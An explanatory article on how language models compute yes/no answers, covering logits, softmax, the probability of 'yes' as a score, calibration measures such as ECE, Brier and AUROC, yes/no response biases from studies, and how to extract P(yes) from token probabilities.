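# Yes/no answers from large language models and the probability of "yes" as a score

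## What a model computes before it says yes or no

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. Software around the network then picks one piece, appends it to the passage and runs the network again. Chat assistants write essays this way, but people also ask them yes/no questions, such as whether an email is a phishing attempt, whether a patch fixes a bug, or whether the last line of a proof is correct.

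Before a language model writes "yes" or "no", it computes a probability for each word. These two probabilities give much more information than the written answer alone.

### From text to a single word

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B has about 248,000, according to *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026).

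At every step the network gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, the logit. It first condenses the whole passage into one list of numbers, h (5,120 of them in Qwen3.8-27B). Training has also left the network with a list of the same length for every token i in the vocabulary, w_i, and a constant b_i. The logit is the product of the two lists plus the constant:

z_i = w_i · h + b_i

Logits can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

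p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the user can often set. At T = 1 it has no effect. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their exponentials are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to about 19.13. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

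A decoding rule then picks a token using these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so in the toy example it picks the leading token about 64% of the time. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 raises that token's probability to 0.869, and raising it to T = 2 reduces the probability to 0.453, but the tokens keep the same order at any temperature. Hydari and Iqbal point out that only the draw is random, since the network computes the same logits every time given the same weights, text and numerical conditions.

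### What the word leaves out

For a yes/no question only two tokens matter (setting aside variants such as "Yes" with a capital). The model usually gives some probability to other openings too, such as "The" or "It", so the usual practice is to rescale the pair until they sum to 1:

P(yes) = p_yes / (p_yes + p_no) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no))), at T = 1

The difference z_yes − z_no is the log odds, the logarithm of P(yes) divided by P(no). It is zero when the two are equal.

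Suppose the logit for "yes" exceeds the logit for "no" by 0.04 on one question and by 4.6 on another. P(yes) is then 0.51 on the first and 0.99 on the second, but greedy decoding writes "yes" both times. A reader who sees only the word can't tell a near coin-flip from near-certainty. Sampling doesn't help much. If the model writes only "yes" or "no", it writes "no" 49% of the time on the first question and 1% of the time on the second, but a single sampled answer isn't enough to tell the two questions apart. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, call the written verdict a "thresholded, one-bit degradation" of the probability behind it.

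P(yes) is similarly spread out on real questions. In *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024) asked a model yes/no questions about short passages and corrected its P(yes) with a statistical method. The corrected value was 0.04 when the question was whether New Balance and Nike are the same company and the passage plainly treated them as two. It was 0.50 when the question was whether the band System of a Down has two singers. That passage lists one member on "lead vocals" and another on "vocals", so 0.50 looks like a fair response to an ambiguity that a one-word answer would have hidden.

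There are three ways to read a model's answer to a yes/no question. The hard answer is the single word "yes" or "no", which any model that writes text can give. P(yes) is the rescaled probability of "yes" at the point where the answer starts. Reading it requires token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. Stated confidence is a probability or percentage that the model writes as text, as in "yes, 90% sure".

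A model's stated confidence, such as "90", is a separate output from P(yes). The model picks the tokens of that number from their own distribution, and nothing in the arithmetic ties the number to the probability that "yes" had a moment earlier. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can have trustworthy token probabilities and untrustworthy stated ones, or the reverse. Sampling the answer repeatedly and counting the yeses also gives a score, but it is coarse (ten samples can only yield multiples of 0.1) and takes several times the computation.

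Post-training is the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a text predictor into an assistant, and it can change how reliable these readings are. A judge model is a language model that grades or checks another system's output, often by answering a yes/no question about it. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision model as one that returns probabilities over fixed answers and writes no text. For a yes/no question, it returns one number between 0 and 1.

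### Five measures on eight cases

The softmax ensures that the probabilities are positive and sum to 1, but statements with a P(yes) of 0.8 may not be true 80% of the time. Checking this requires statements with known answers, and the standard measures each assess a different property of the scores. Here is an invented set of eight statements, four true and four false, with the P(yes) that a model might give them.

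| Case | Truth | P(yes) | Hard answer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 0.99 | yes | 0.0001 |
| B | true | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
| C | true | 0.90 | yes | 0.0100 |
| D | false | 0.85 | yes | 0.7225 |
| E | true | 0.81 | yes | 0.0361 |
| F | false | 0.69 | yes | 0.4761 |
| G | false | 0.60 | yes | 0.3600 |
| H | false | 0.51 | yes | 0.2601 |

**Accuracy** is the share of yes/no answers that are correct. All eight scores are above 0.5, so the model answers "yes" all eight times and is right four times. Its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance.

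Accuracy also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of true cases in the data. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists, gives an example in its online guide, a made-up year of rain forecasts that are right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%. It rained on only 105 days that year, so forecasting "no rain" every day would have been right 71% of the time.

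**Calibration** is agreement between probability and frequency. In the standard illustration, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), about 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The natural version for yes/no scores is that about 70% of the cases scored 0.7 are true. Many papers instead compare the model's confidence in whichever answer it chose with how often that answer was right. The two versions can give different numbers, but they agree for the cases scored 0.7 because the model answers "yes" to all of them.

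**Expected calibration error (ECE)** puts a number on the disagreement. Sort the cases into bins of similar score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of true cases, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |share true in bin b − average score in bin b|

With bins 0.25 wide, cases A to E fall into the top bin. Their average score is 0.90 and four of the five are true, a gap of 0.10. Cases F to H fall into the next bin. Their average score is 0.60 and none is true, a gap of 0.60. The ECE is 5/8 × 0.10 + 3/8 × 0.60 = 0.29, which is poor on a scale where zero is perfect.

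**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a true case as 1 and a false one as 0. A lower score is better. The last column of the table adds up to 1.867, and dividing by eight gives a score of 0.23. The four false statements account for nearly all of that total, and case D alone accounts for more than a third.

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a rule that would not tempt forecasters to misstate their probabilities. He thought that anyone who forecast only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". A hard yes or no amounts to a forecast of one or zero. Brier summed the errors over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and gives yes/no questions twice the score of the modern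 scale. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 92,000 questions for language models and decision models, still reports results on the original scale, so readers comparing its figures with others need to check which scale applies.

**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) interpreted it this way for radiology, where the cases were diseased and healthy patients. Four true and four false statements make 16 pairs. A, B and C each score higher than all four false statements, which puts 12 pairs in the right order. E, the fourth true statement, scores higher than F, G and H but lower than D, which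 adds three more. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or 0.94. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

As with calibration, some papers compute AUROC over right and wrong answers, to test whether right answers get higher confidence, while others compute it over true and false cases. The two methods again give the same result here only because every answer is "yes".

### Why ranking and calibration come apart

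The same eight scores rank true statements above false ones very well, but they are all too high, so their calibration is bad and their accuracy is no better than chance.

One way to see this is to lower them. Divide the odds of "yes" by four in every case, which is the same as subtracting about 1.4 from the log odds. The scores become 0.96, 0.83, 0.69, 0.59, 0.52, 0.36, 0.27 and 0.21. No case has overtaken another, so the AUROC is still 15/16. But the last three cases have dropped below 0.5 and now come out as "no", which is correct, and the other measures improve as well. (The four is a convenient choice made with the answers in view. On real data one would have to estimate it from one set of cases and test it on another.)

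The table compares these scores with two extremes: assigning each hard answer a probability of 1, and assigning every statement the base rate of 0.5.

| Score for the eight cases | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard answer, taken as 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P(yes) | 50% | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| P(yes), odds divided by four | 88% | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 for every case | 50% | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

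The bottom row is perfectly calibrated, since half of the statements scored 0.5 are true, but the scores don't help a user tell which half. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense criticize ECE for this reason, since a model can push it towards zero just by predicting the overall average. The Brier score is less vulnerable to this because it rewards probabilities for being informative as well as calibrated, and it ranks the constant 0.5 last among the three sets of probabilities.

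Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. For the scores with the odds divided by four, using ten bins instead of four would give 0.18, and a single bin would give 0.05. With only eight cases, none of these figures would mean much in practice.

AUROC, by contrast, measures only how well the scores rank true statements above false ones, so it misses scores that are all too low or too high. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves AUROC unchanged but can raise or lower the Brier score. A model could give every true statement a score of 0.02 and every false one 0.01 and still have a perfect AUROC.

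Whether scores need to be calibrated or only correctly ordered depends on how they are used. Suppose a team can check only 50 of a model's 1,000 answers by hand and wants the 50 most doubtful. Gulati and Wunder note that this choice depends only on the order of the scores, so calibration doesn't matter. Suppose instead that a system blocks a payment whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 20%. The values of the scores then matter, because if they are all too high, the system will block payments that should have gone through.

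Fixing the numbers is often easier than fixing their order, because a simple shift like the one above can correct much of the error in the numbers but can't repair a bad ordering. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates how many correct answers a model must withhold because of a bad ordering, which it measures by AUROC over right and wrong answers. Published values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a model that is wrong 25% of the time can cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, but this also withholds 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still withholds about 28% of them.

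## Why the written yes or no can be wrong

The written answer can be wrong even when the model's probabilities favor the right one, because sampling sometimes picks the less likely word. It can also be wrong because the model tends to answer "yes", or tends to answer "no", regardless of the right answer. Reading P(yes) reveals the first kind of error, but it helps with the second only if the reader also stops using 0.5 as the cutoff.

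### When sampling picks the less likely word

A developer fine-tuned a model to write only "yes" or "no" and noticed that it occasionally wrote the word with the lower probability. In one case the text was "yes", but the service reported log probabilities of −0.0232 for "no" and −3.7727 for "yes". A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so exponentiating gives the probabilities back:

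exp(−0.0232) = 0.977 for "no", and exp(−3.7727) = 0.023 for "yes"

The exponential is the correct formula. Replacing it with the sigmoid function, as the developer considered, wouldn't remove the mismatch, because both functions keep the two numbers in the same order. The likely explanation is sampling. At a temperature of 1, a word with a probability of 0.023 comes up about once in 43 draws, so 1,000 questions like this one would produce about 23 yes answers.

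Sampling lowers accuracy more when the two probabilities are closer. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 on each of many questions, and that answer is right 70% of the time. Greedy decoding gets 70% of the questions right. Sampling is right when it draws the favored answer and that answer is correct (0.7 × 0.7), or when it draws the other answer and that one is correct (0.3 × 0.3), for a total of 58%. At a probability of 0.977, accuracy falls only from 97.7% to 95.5%.

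*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* tested OpenAI's GPT-4o by asking it each question 1,000 times. One question was the trolley problem, which asks whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. GPT-4o answered "yes" 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7% of the time, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the rest. When asked whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, it never answered "yes" and answered "no" 89% of the time. If each question had been asked only once, GPT-4o could have answered "no" to both, which would have hidden this difference.

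Greedy decoding removes errors caused by random sampling, and taking the majority of many samples nearly does, but neither removes a model's bias toward one answer. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatical, and repeated every question ten times. On average, 1.84 of the ten answers differed from the model's majority answer. Keeping only the majority answer for each sentence raised accuracy on the grammatical sentences but lowered it on the ungrammatical ones, because the models had been answering "yes" to most sentences of both kinds.

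### A threshold that nobody chose

When an answer opens with "yes" or "no", which isn't always the case, greedy decoding writes "yes" if the log odds are above zero, or equivalently if P(yes) is above 0.5. The written yes or no therefore depends on a built-in threshold, and nobody has checked whether that threshold separates true cases from false ones.

A response bias is a lean towards "yes" or "no" that doesn't depend on the right answer. In the simplest picture, it adds the same amount b to the log odds of every case:

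log odds = e + b

Here e is the part that depends on the case. The model writes "yes" when e is greater than −b, so if b is −1.5, the evidence for "yes" has to exceed 1.5.

Suppose every true case has log odds of −0.5 and every false case has log odds of −2.5. P(yes) is 0.38 for the true cases and 0.08 for the false ones. Both are below 0.5, so the model answers "no" every time. On a set with equal numbers of true and false cases, its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Yet every true case scores higher than every false one, so the AUROC is 1.

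Treating any P(yes) above 0.5 as a "yes" would not change the answers here, because greedy decoding already applies that rule. Any threshold between 0.08 and 0.38 would make every answer correct, but finding that range requires some cases with known answers. Ranking the cases by P(yes) needs no threshold and puts the true cases first.

Averaging the probabilities also uses information that is lost in the written yes or no. If three phrasings of a question give P(yes) of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90, the majority answer is "no", but the average is 0.60. Averaging doesn't remove a lean that all three phrasings share. Removing it requires asking the question in opposite directions. Subtracting one log odds from the other then cancels the lean, provided it attaches to the word "yes" or "no" and stays the same when the question is reversed. The table applies this to the example, with e equal to +1 for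 true statements and −1 for false ones, and b equal to −1.5.

| Statement | Log odds, "Is it true?" | Log odds, "Is it false?" | Written answers | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −0.5 | −2.5 | no, no | +1 |
| False | −2.5 | −0.5 | no, no | −1 |

A model contradicts itself if it answers "no" both when asked whether a statement is true and when asked whether it is false. Researchers can use such contradictions to detect a lean toward "yes" or "no", even on questions that have no agreed answer.

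### Which way models lean

Moral dilemmas are an example of such questions. Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* uses this pair to illustrate how language models tend to answer "no" to both.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with hundreds of people on questions like these. In dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the "yes" and "no" wordings. 404 Media reports that the difference ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). The models also favored inaction more strongly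 than people did, but that can't explain the whole effect, because rewording the question changed the answers even when the physical action stayed the same. GPT-4o was an exception to the lean towards "no", according to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*.

The last experiment, described by Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, tested where the lean comes from by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the original text predictor, the version Meta tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, a version fitted to data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed a strong lean towards "no". This is good evidence that post-training can create a lean, though it comes from a single model family.

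Other models tend toward the opposite answer. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, using 14,320 questions about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, does it follow that Savir is probably at the party if Savir must be there (yes), or if Savir might be there (no)? The researchers set the temperature to 0, so sampling error did not affect the results, and turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could.

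They measured each model's lean toward "yes" as its accuracy on questions where "yes" is right minus its accuracy on questions where "no" is right. A model that always answers "yes" scores +1, and one that always answers "no" scores −1. The results ranged from +0.84 for the smallest Qwen 3 model to −0.66 for the smallest Gemma 4 model. Scores also varied with size and version within a family. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, for example, scored −0.57. Among larger commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −0.25. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) also found that the lean varies by model family.

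Overall accuracy can hide an extreme bias toward one answer. The smallest Qwen 3 model got 54.8% of the questions right, slightly better than chance. But on questions without negation, it was right 99.7% of the time when the inference was valid and 3% of the time when it wasn't. Hasan and colleagues therefore report a "competence floor", which is the lower of a model's accuracy on questions where the correct answer is yes and its accuracy on questions where it is no. Coin-flipping gives a floor of 0.5, and only nine of the 29 models did better.

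The floor is a good test of the answers a model writes, but a low floor doesn't show that the model can't tell valid inferences from invalid ones. The invented model above answers "no" every time, so it would have a floor of 0 even though its AUROC is 1. Checking whether a model with a low floor can tell them apart requires the probabilities, and these results use only the first word of the answer.

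### How much the wording changes

Hasan and colleagues also found that two ways of negating the same question can give very different results. When the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time. When it used "not correct" or "not valid", accuracy fell to 17.5%, and the share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. Some of this may be a matter of interpretation, because in everyday English, people who think a claim is correct often answer "yes" to "Is it not correct that...?", while the benchmark treats that "yes" as an error. Developers who want a clear answer are better off avoiding this wording.

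Changes in wording that are less obviously ambiguous also affect the answer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey question asserts, known as acquiescence. Braun worded each of 7,595 questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish in five ways, and put the resulting 37,975 variations to five models. The neutral version offered two named options, such as "Valid" or "Void". Another asked a plain yes/no question about the first option, and the other three began "Do you agree", "Don't you agree" and "Do you disagree".

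The English results went against acquiescence. The models answered "no" to the plain question 31% to 203% more often than they chose the second option in the neutral version. GPT-4o, for instance, answered "no" 2,145 times but chose the second option 1,265 times. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern. Braun also reports more "no" answers to the English "Do you disagree" questions in four of the five models. Since "no" has the opposite meaning there, he concludes that the models lean towards the word itself and not towards disagreement.

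His counts support this conclusion less well than they appear to. For the "disagree" questions, he compares "no" answers with choices of the second option, although "no" corresponds to the first. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times in the neutral version, so consistent answers would have included 2,129 noes to "Do you disagree", but it gave only 1,476.

Comparing "Do you agree" with "Do you disagree" avoids the neutral version. A model that treated them as opposites would answer "yes" to exactly half of the combined questions. By Braun's counts, GPT-4o answered "yes" 49% of the time, while the other four models leaned towards "yes", at between 60% and 65%. The experiment shows clearly that rewording a question changes the answers, but whether the models lean towards "no" depends on which wordings are compared.

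The plain yes/no question was sometimes more accurate than the neutral version. On a task about whether contracts limit liability, Llama 3.1 8B got 80% right with the yes/no question. With the neutral version, it chose "Cap" for nearly every clause and got 50% right. An increase in "no" answers can therefore introduce a bias or correct an existing one.

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, compared yes/no answers with ratings on a scale. They gave five models descriptions of survey respondents and asked them to answer as those people would, at a temperature of 0. One task covered 210 value statements on questions such as whether abortion should be legal. If ratings above the midpoint of a 0-to-10 scale count as support, the models supported 74.5% of the statements when rating them, but only 60.7% when answering yes or no.

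The difference could come from the scale instead of the yes/no question, since a noncommittal 6 counts as supporting the statement. The second task helps check this because people had already rated its 213 news headlines. Across the models, Lu and colleagues found no systematic difference between the scale ratings and the human ratings, but the binary answers were too negative.

That second task also separates, at least partly, a lean towards the word "no" from a lean towards negative judgments. The models rated 39.9% of headlines as positive on the scale. With the arbitrary labels K and L for positive and negative, the figure fell to 24.6%, so they leaned towards negative judgments even without the words "yes" and "no". When the question was whether the headline was negative, so that "no" meant positive, the figure rose to 59.3%. In that version, the lean towards the word "no" outweighed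 the lean towards negative judgments.

### What the lean attaches to

A model that answers "no" too often might favor the word "no", the option listed last, or the act of rejecting a claim. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) designed an experiment to separate these biases, using ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Huang varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, which answer appeared first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. The models also rated each course of action on a scale, which measured their position without a two-way choice.

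Huang measures lean on a scale from −1 (always answering "no" to both the "approve" and the "oppose" question) to +1 (always answering "yes" to both). Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70, and a preference for the option printed last, which is also "no" in the usual "yes or no" order, accounted for the other −0.21. With neutral labels, the model showed almost no preference for accepting or rejecting the claim in the question.

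OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed nearly the opposite pattern. Its score on the yes/no questions was just −0.08, so it would have passed a test that only reversed the question. With neutral labels, however, it favored whichever answer affirmed the claim, by 0.42 on the same scale. Replacing "yes" and "no" with other labels doesn't guarantee a neutral question, because those labels can also bias the answer. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) reports that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to shift models' answers.

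Huang's results also support the hidden-threshold picture. The "approve" and "oppose" wordings led to the same decision when a model's ratings clearly favored one course of action, but to different decisions when the ratings were close. A constant shift in the log odds would have this effect, because it changes P(yes) a lot near 0.5 and very little near 0 or 1. For example, adding 1.5 to log odds of 0 raises P(yes) from 0.50 to 0.82, but adding it to log odds of 5 raises P(yes) only from 0.993 to 0.998.

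Huang fitted the two wordings with a curve of this kind:

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here σ is the function that turns log odds into a probability, θ is the model's position on the scale, and p is the chance that it endorses a given course of action. The lean m pushes the two wordings in opposite directions, and s sets how sharply the answer switches from one side to the other. A test of easy questions will show little lean even in a model that has a large one, so a tester who wants to measure the lean needs cases that are close for the model.

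When only the decision matters, another remedy is to let the model answer in its own words and have a second model classify the answer. In Huang's tests, 97.5% of the free-text answers contained a clear decision according to both judge models. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers both scored, and the decisions matched the scale ratings well, with a typical correlation of 0.87. The method needs an extra model call and doesn't produce P(yes), so it suits one-off decisions better than ranking thousands of cases.

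### The dispute over grammaticality judgments

An earlier argument about yes-bias was over whether a direct question is a fair test of what a model has learned. It began with an experiment by Dentella and colleagues, who tested text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT between November 2022 and February 2023. Half of their 80 sentences were grammatical, but 74.7% of the models' 2,400 answers were "yes". Overall accuracy was 57%. Text-davinci-003 accepted nearly all the grammatical sentences and most of the ungrammatical ones. The researchers concluded that the models lacked the stable knowledge of grammar that people have.

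Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had already questioned this kind of test. A language model gives any sentence a probability, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. A model that has learned English agreement should give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". To answer a question about whether a sentence is good English, the model must also understand the question and report a judgment. In four experiments with six models, comparing probabilities generally worked at least as well as asking the model. Hu and Levy argue that a wrong answer to a direct question therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

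In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Dentella's sentences. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, and checked whether the model gave the grammatical version the higher probability. It nearly always did, except on sentences with one clause nested inside another, where people also scored below 50%.

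They also repeated the direct question with the exact instructions given to the human participants, which asked for C (correct) or N (not correct). The yes-bias disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants, but text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 stayed near chance, even though text-davinci-003 no longer had the bias.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that choosing the better of two sentences is easier than judging one sentence alone. If sentence probability reveals grammaticality, they argued, some cutoff should separate the grammatical sentences from the rest. The best cutoff they found in Hu's data was only 60% accurate for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, about the same as the original yes/no answers. They also found at least one dubious score in the new question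 data, where Hu's team had counted a reply ending "John and Karen C" as the answer C.

Both results can be true. The probability of a sentence also depends on its length and on how common its words are, so a long grammatical sentence can easily be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. Comparing two nearly identical sentences removes most of the effect of length and word frequency, but applying a single cutoff to all sentences doesn't. The paired test is good evidence that the models had learned the grammatical contrasts, but it doesn't show that they could judge a sentence by itself, which is what Dentella and colleagues asked them to do.

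The dispute also does not show that P(yes) is better than the written answer. The "direct" measurement in these papers is the probability of the sentence being tested. In their own experiments, Hu and Levy scored yes/no questions by the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" rather than the written word, so their comparison includes P(yes) as one way of asking the model. A model can do worse on a yes/no question than its sentence probabilities suggest, even when it is scored by P(yes).

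Sentence probabilities also work for fewer questions than asking the model does. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) gives the example of an ambiguous "he" that could refer to either John or Bill. The probability of "he" is the same under both readings, so the researcher has to ask the model who "he" is. Most practical yes/no questions have the same problem. For example, the probability of an email's text measures how predictable the wording is, which is a poor guide to whether the email is a phishing attempt.

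## How the probability of "yes" is read from a model

A user can read P(yes) from a single run of the network, before the model has written anything. The arithmetic takes two lines, but it is harder to decide which tokens count as a yes or a no and to make sure that the answer starts where the user reads the probabilities.

### The procedure step by step

1. Write a prompt that ends exactly where the answer should start.
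2. Run the model once and take its probability for every possible next token.
3. List the tokens that mean yes and the tokens that mean no, including versions with capitals or a leading space.
4. Add up the probabilities in each list.
5. Divide the yes total by the sum of the two totals. The result is P(yes).
6. Record how much probability fell on tokens in neither list.

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) followed these steps with 25 open-weight models, asking each whether it agreed with 4,407 statements such as "A ball is round". Every prompt ended by telling the model to start its answer with "yes" or "no". Without this instruction, a model may start with "I agree" or some reasoning, which makes the answer harder to find. The researchers also asked each question in a new session, because earlier answers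 can influence later ones.

With a chat model, the prompt in step 1 also has to include the marker that opens the model's own turn, because developers train these models on conversations in which special markers separate the turns. Standard software has an option to add this marker at the end of the prompt. In *ALMANACS*, a benchmark for explanations of model behavior, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) also wrote the word "Answer:" after the marker, at the start of the assistant's turn. They did this for the chat model Vicuna, with a prompt that described an assistant that always gives a simple yes or no.

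Step 3 requires care because a model's vocabulary can contain many tokens for each answer. In the vocabulary of DBRX, one of the open-weight models in the commonsense test, Nguyen and colleagues counted 16 tokens as "yes" and 30 as "no". These lists can't be reused for other model families, which have their own vocabularies.

Mills and colleagues state the calculation in terms of the logits z. If Y is the set of yes tokens and N the set of no tokens, then

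P(yes) = Σ_{t in Y} exp(z_t) / Σ_{t in Y or N} exp(z_t)

answer mass = Σ_{t in Y or N} exp(z_t) / Σ_{all t} exp(z_t)

The answer mass is the total probability that the next token is any form of "yes" or "no".

| Next token | Probability | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.46 | yes |
| " yes" (with a leading space) | 0.08 | yes |
| "No" | 0.30 | no |
| "no" | 0.06 | no |
| All other tokens | 0.10 | neither |

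The yes tokens add up to 0.54 and the no tokens to 0.36, so the answer mass is 0.90. P(yes) is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60, and the log odds are ln(0.54 / 0.36) = 0.41. A user who left out the yes token with a leading space would get a P(yes) of 0.46 / 0.82 = 0.56.

Adding up the probabilities of each answer's variants can reverse the answer. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.30, " yes" has 0.25 and "No" has 0.45. Greedy decoding picks "No" because it is the most probable single token, but P(yes) is 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55.

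### Probability that falls outside yes and no

In the example, a tenth of the probability went to other openings. Dividing by 0.90 assumes that those replies would split 60 to 40 like the rest, which may not be true. If all of them meant yes, 64% of replies would be a yes, and if none did, 54% would be. With an answer mass of m, the share of replies that mean yes lies between m × P(yes) and m × P(yes) + (1 − m), provided that replies opening with "yes" or "no" mean what they seem to. This range is narrow when the answer mass is 0.90. With an answer mass of 0.20 and the same P(yes) of 0.60, it runs from 0.12 to 0.92, so readers can infer very little from the score about what the model would write.

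*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a quick test of whether the outside probability could change which answer comes out ahead. It can't if it is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. In the example, the outside probability is 0.10 and the gap is 0.54 − 0.36 = 0.18, so "yes" stays ahead. If the user had counted only "Yes" and "No", the outside probability would have been 0.24 and the gap 0.16, and the test would have been inconclusive. Even when the test shows that the top answer can't change, the value of P(yes) can still be inaccurate.

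Some users skip the rescaling and take the raw yes total as the score. This mixes how strongly the model favors yes with how likely it is to answer directly. Compare the case above with another in which the yes tokens have 0.45, the no tokens have 0.05 and other openings have 0.50. The first case has the higher raw total, 0.54 to 0.45, but the second has the higher rescaled score, 0.90 to 0.60. The rescaled order makes more sense when the other openings are mostly preambles, but neither score describes the case well when they are mostly refusals. Nguyen and colleagues dropped such tokens and rescaled, giving the example of "As", from replies that begin "As an AI model I cannot".

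Rescaling is most misleading when the answer mass is tiny, which can easily happen with current chat models if the prompt doesn't specify how the reply should begin. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) measured first-token probabilities on grade-school math problems. The chat version of Gemma4-31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995. If "The" had that probability on a yes/no question, the yes and no tokens would share at most 0.005. Suppose "Yes" gets 0.0004 and "No" gets 0.0001. P(yes) is then 0.80, which looks fairly confident, but the model would open with either word only once in 2,000 replies.

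Storing the answer mass with every score is therefore useful. If the mass is low in only a few cases, those cases need to be checked separately, but if it is low in most cases, the prompt needs rewriting.

### What services let users read

Anyone running an open-weight model can read the probability of every token. Commercial services show less, and how much they show varies by model. Nguyen and colleagues could read the 20 most probable tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but had to estimate P(yes) for GPT-5 and several other models by asking the same question many times. In *MoVa*, a study of how well models detect moral themes in text, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek's own service returned log probabilities for DeepSeek-V3, but all were −9999.

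| Model | What the researchers could read | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, run locally | Every token | Nguyen and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Top 20 tokens | Nguyen and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | Top 20 tokens | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Written answers only, 48 per question | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Claude 3, Mistral-Large | Written answers only, 23 per question | Nguyen and colleagues |
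| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Written answers only, 50 per question | Nguyen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3, official service | Unusable values | Chen and colleagues |

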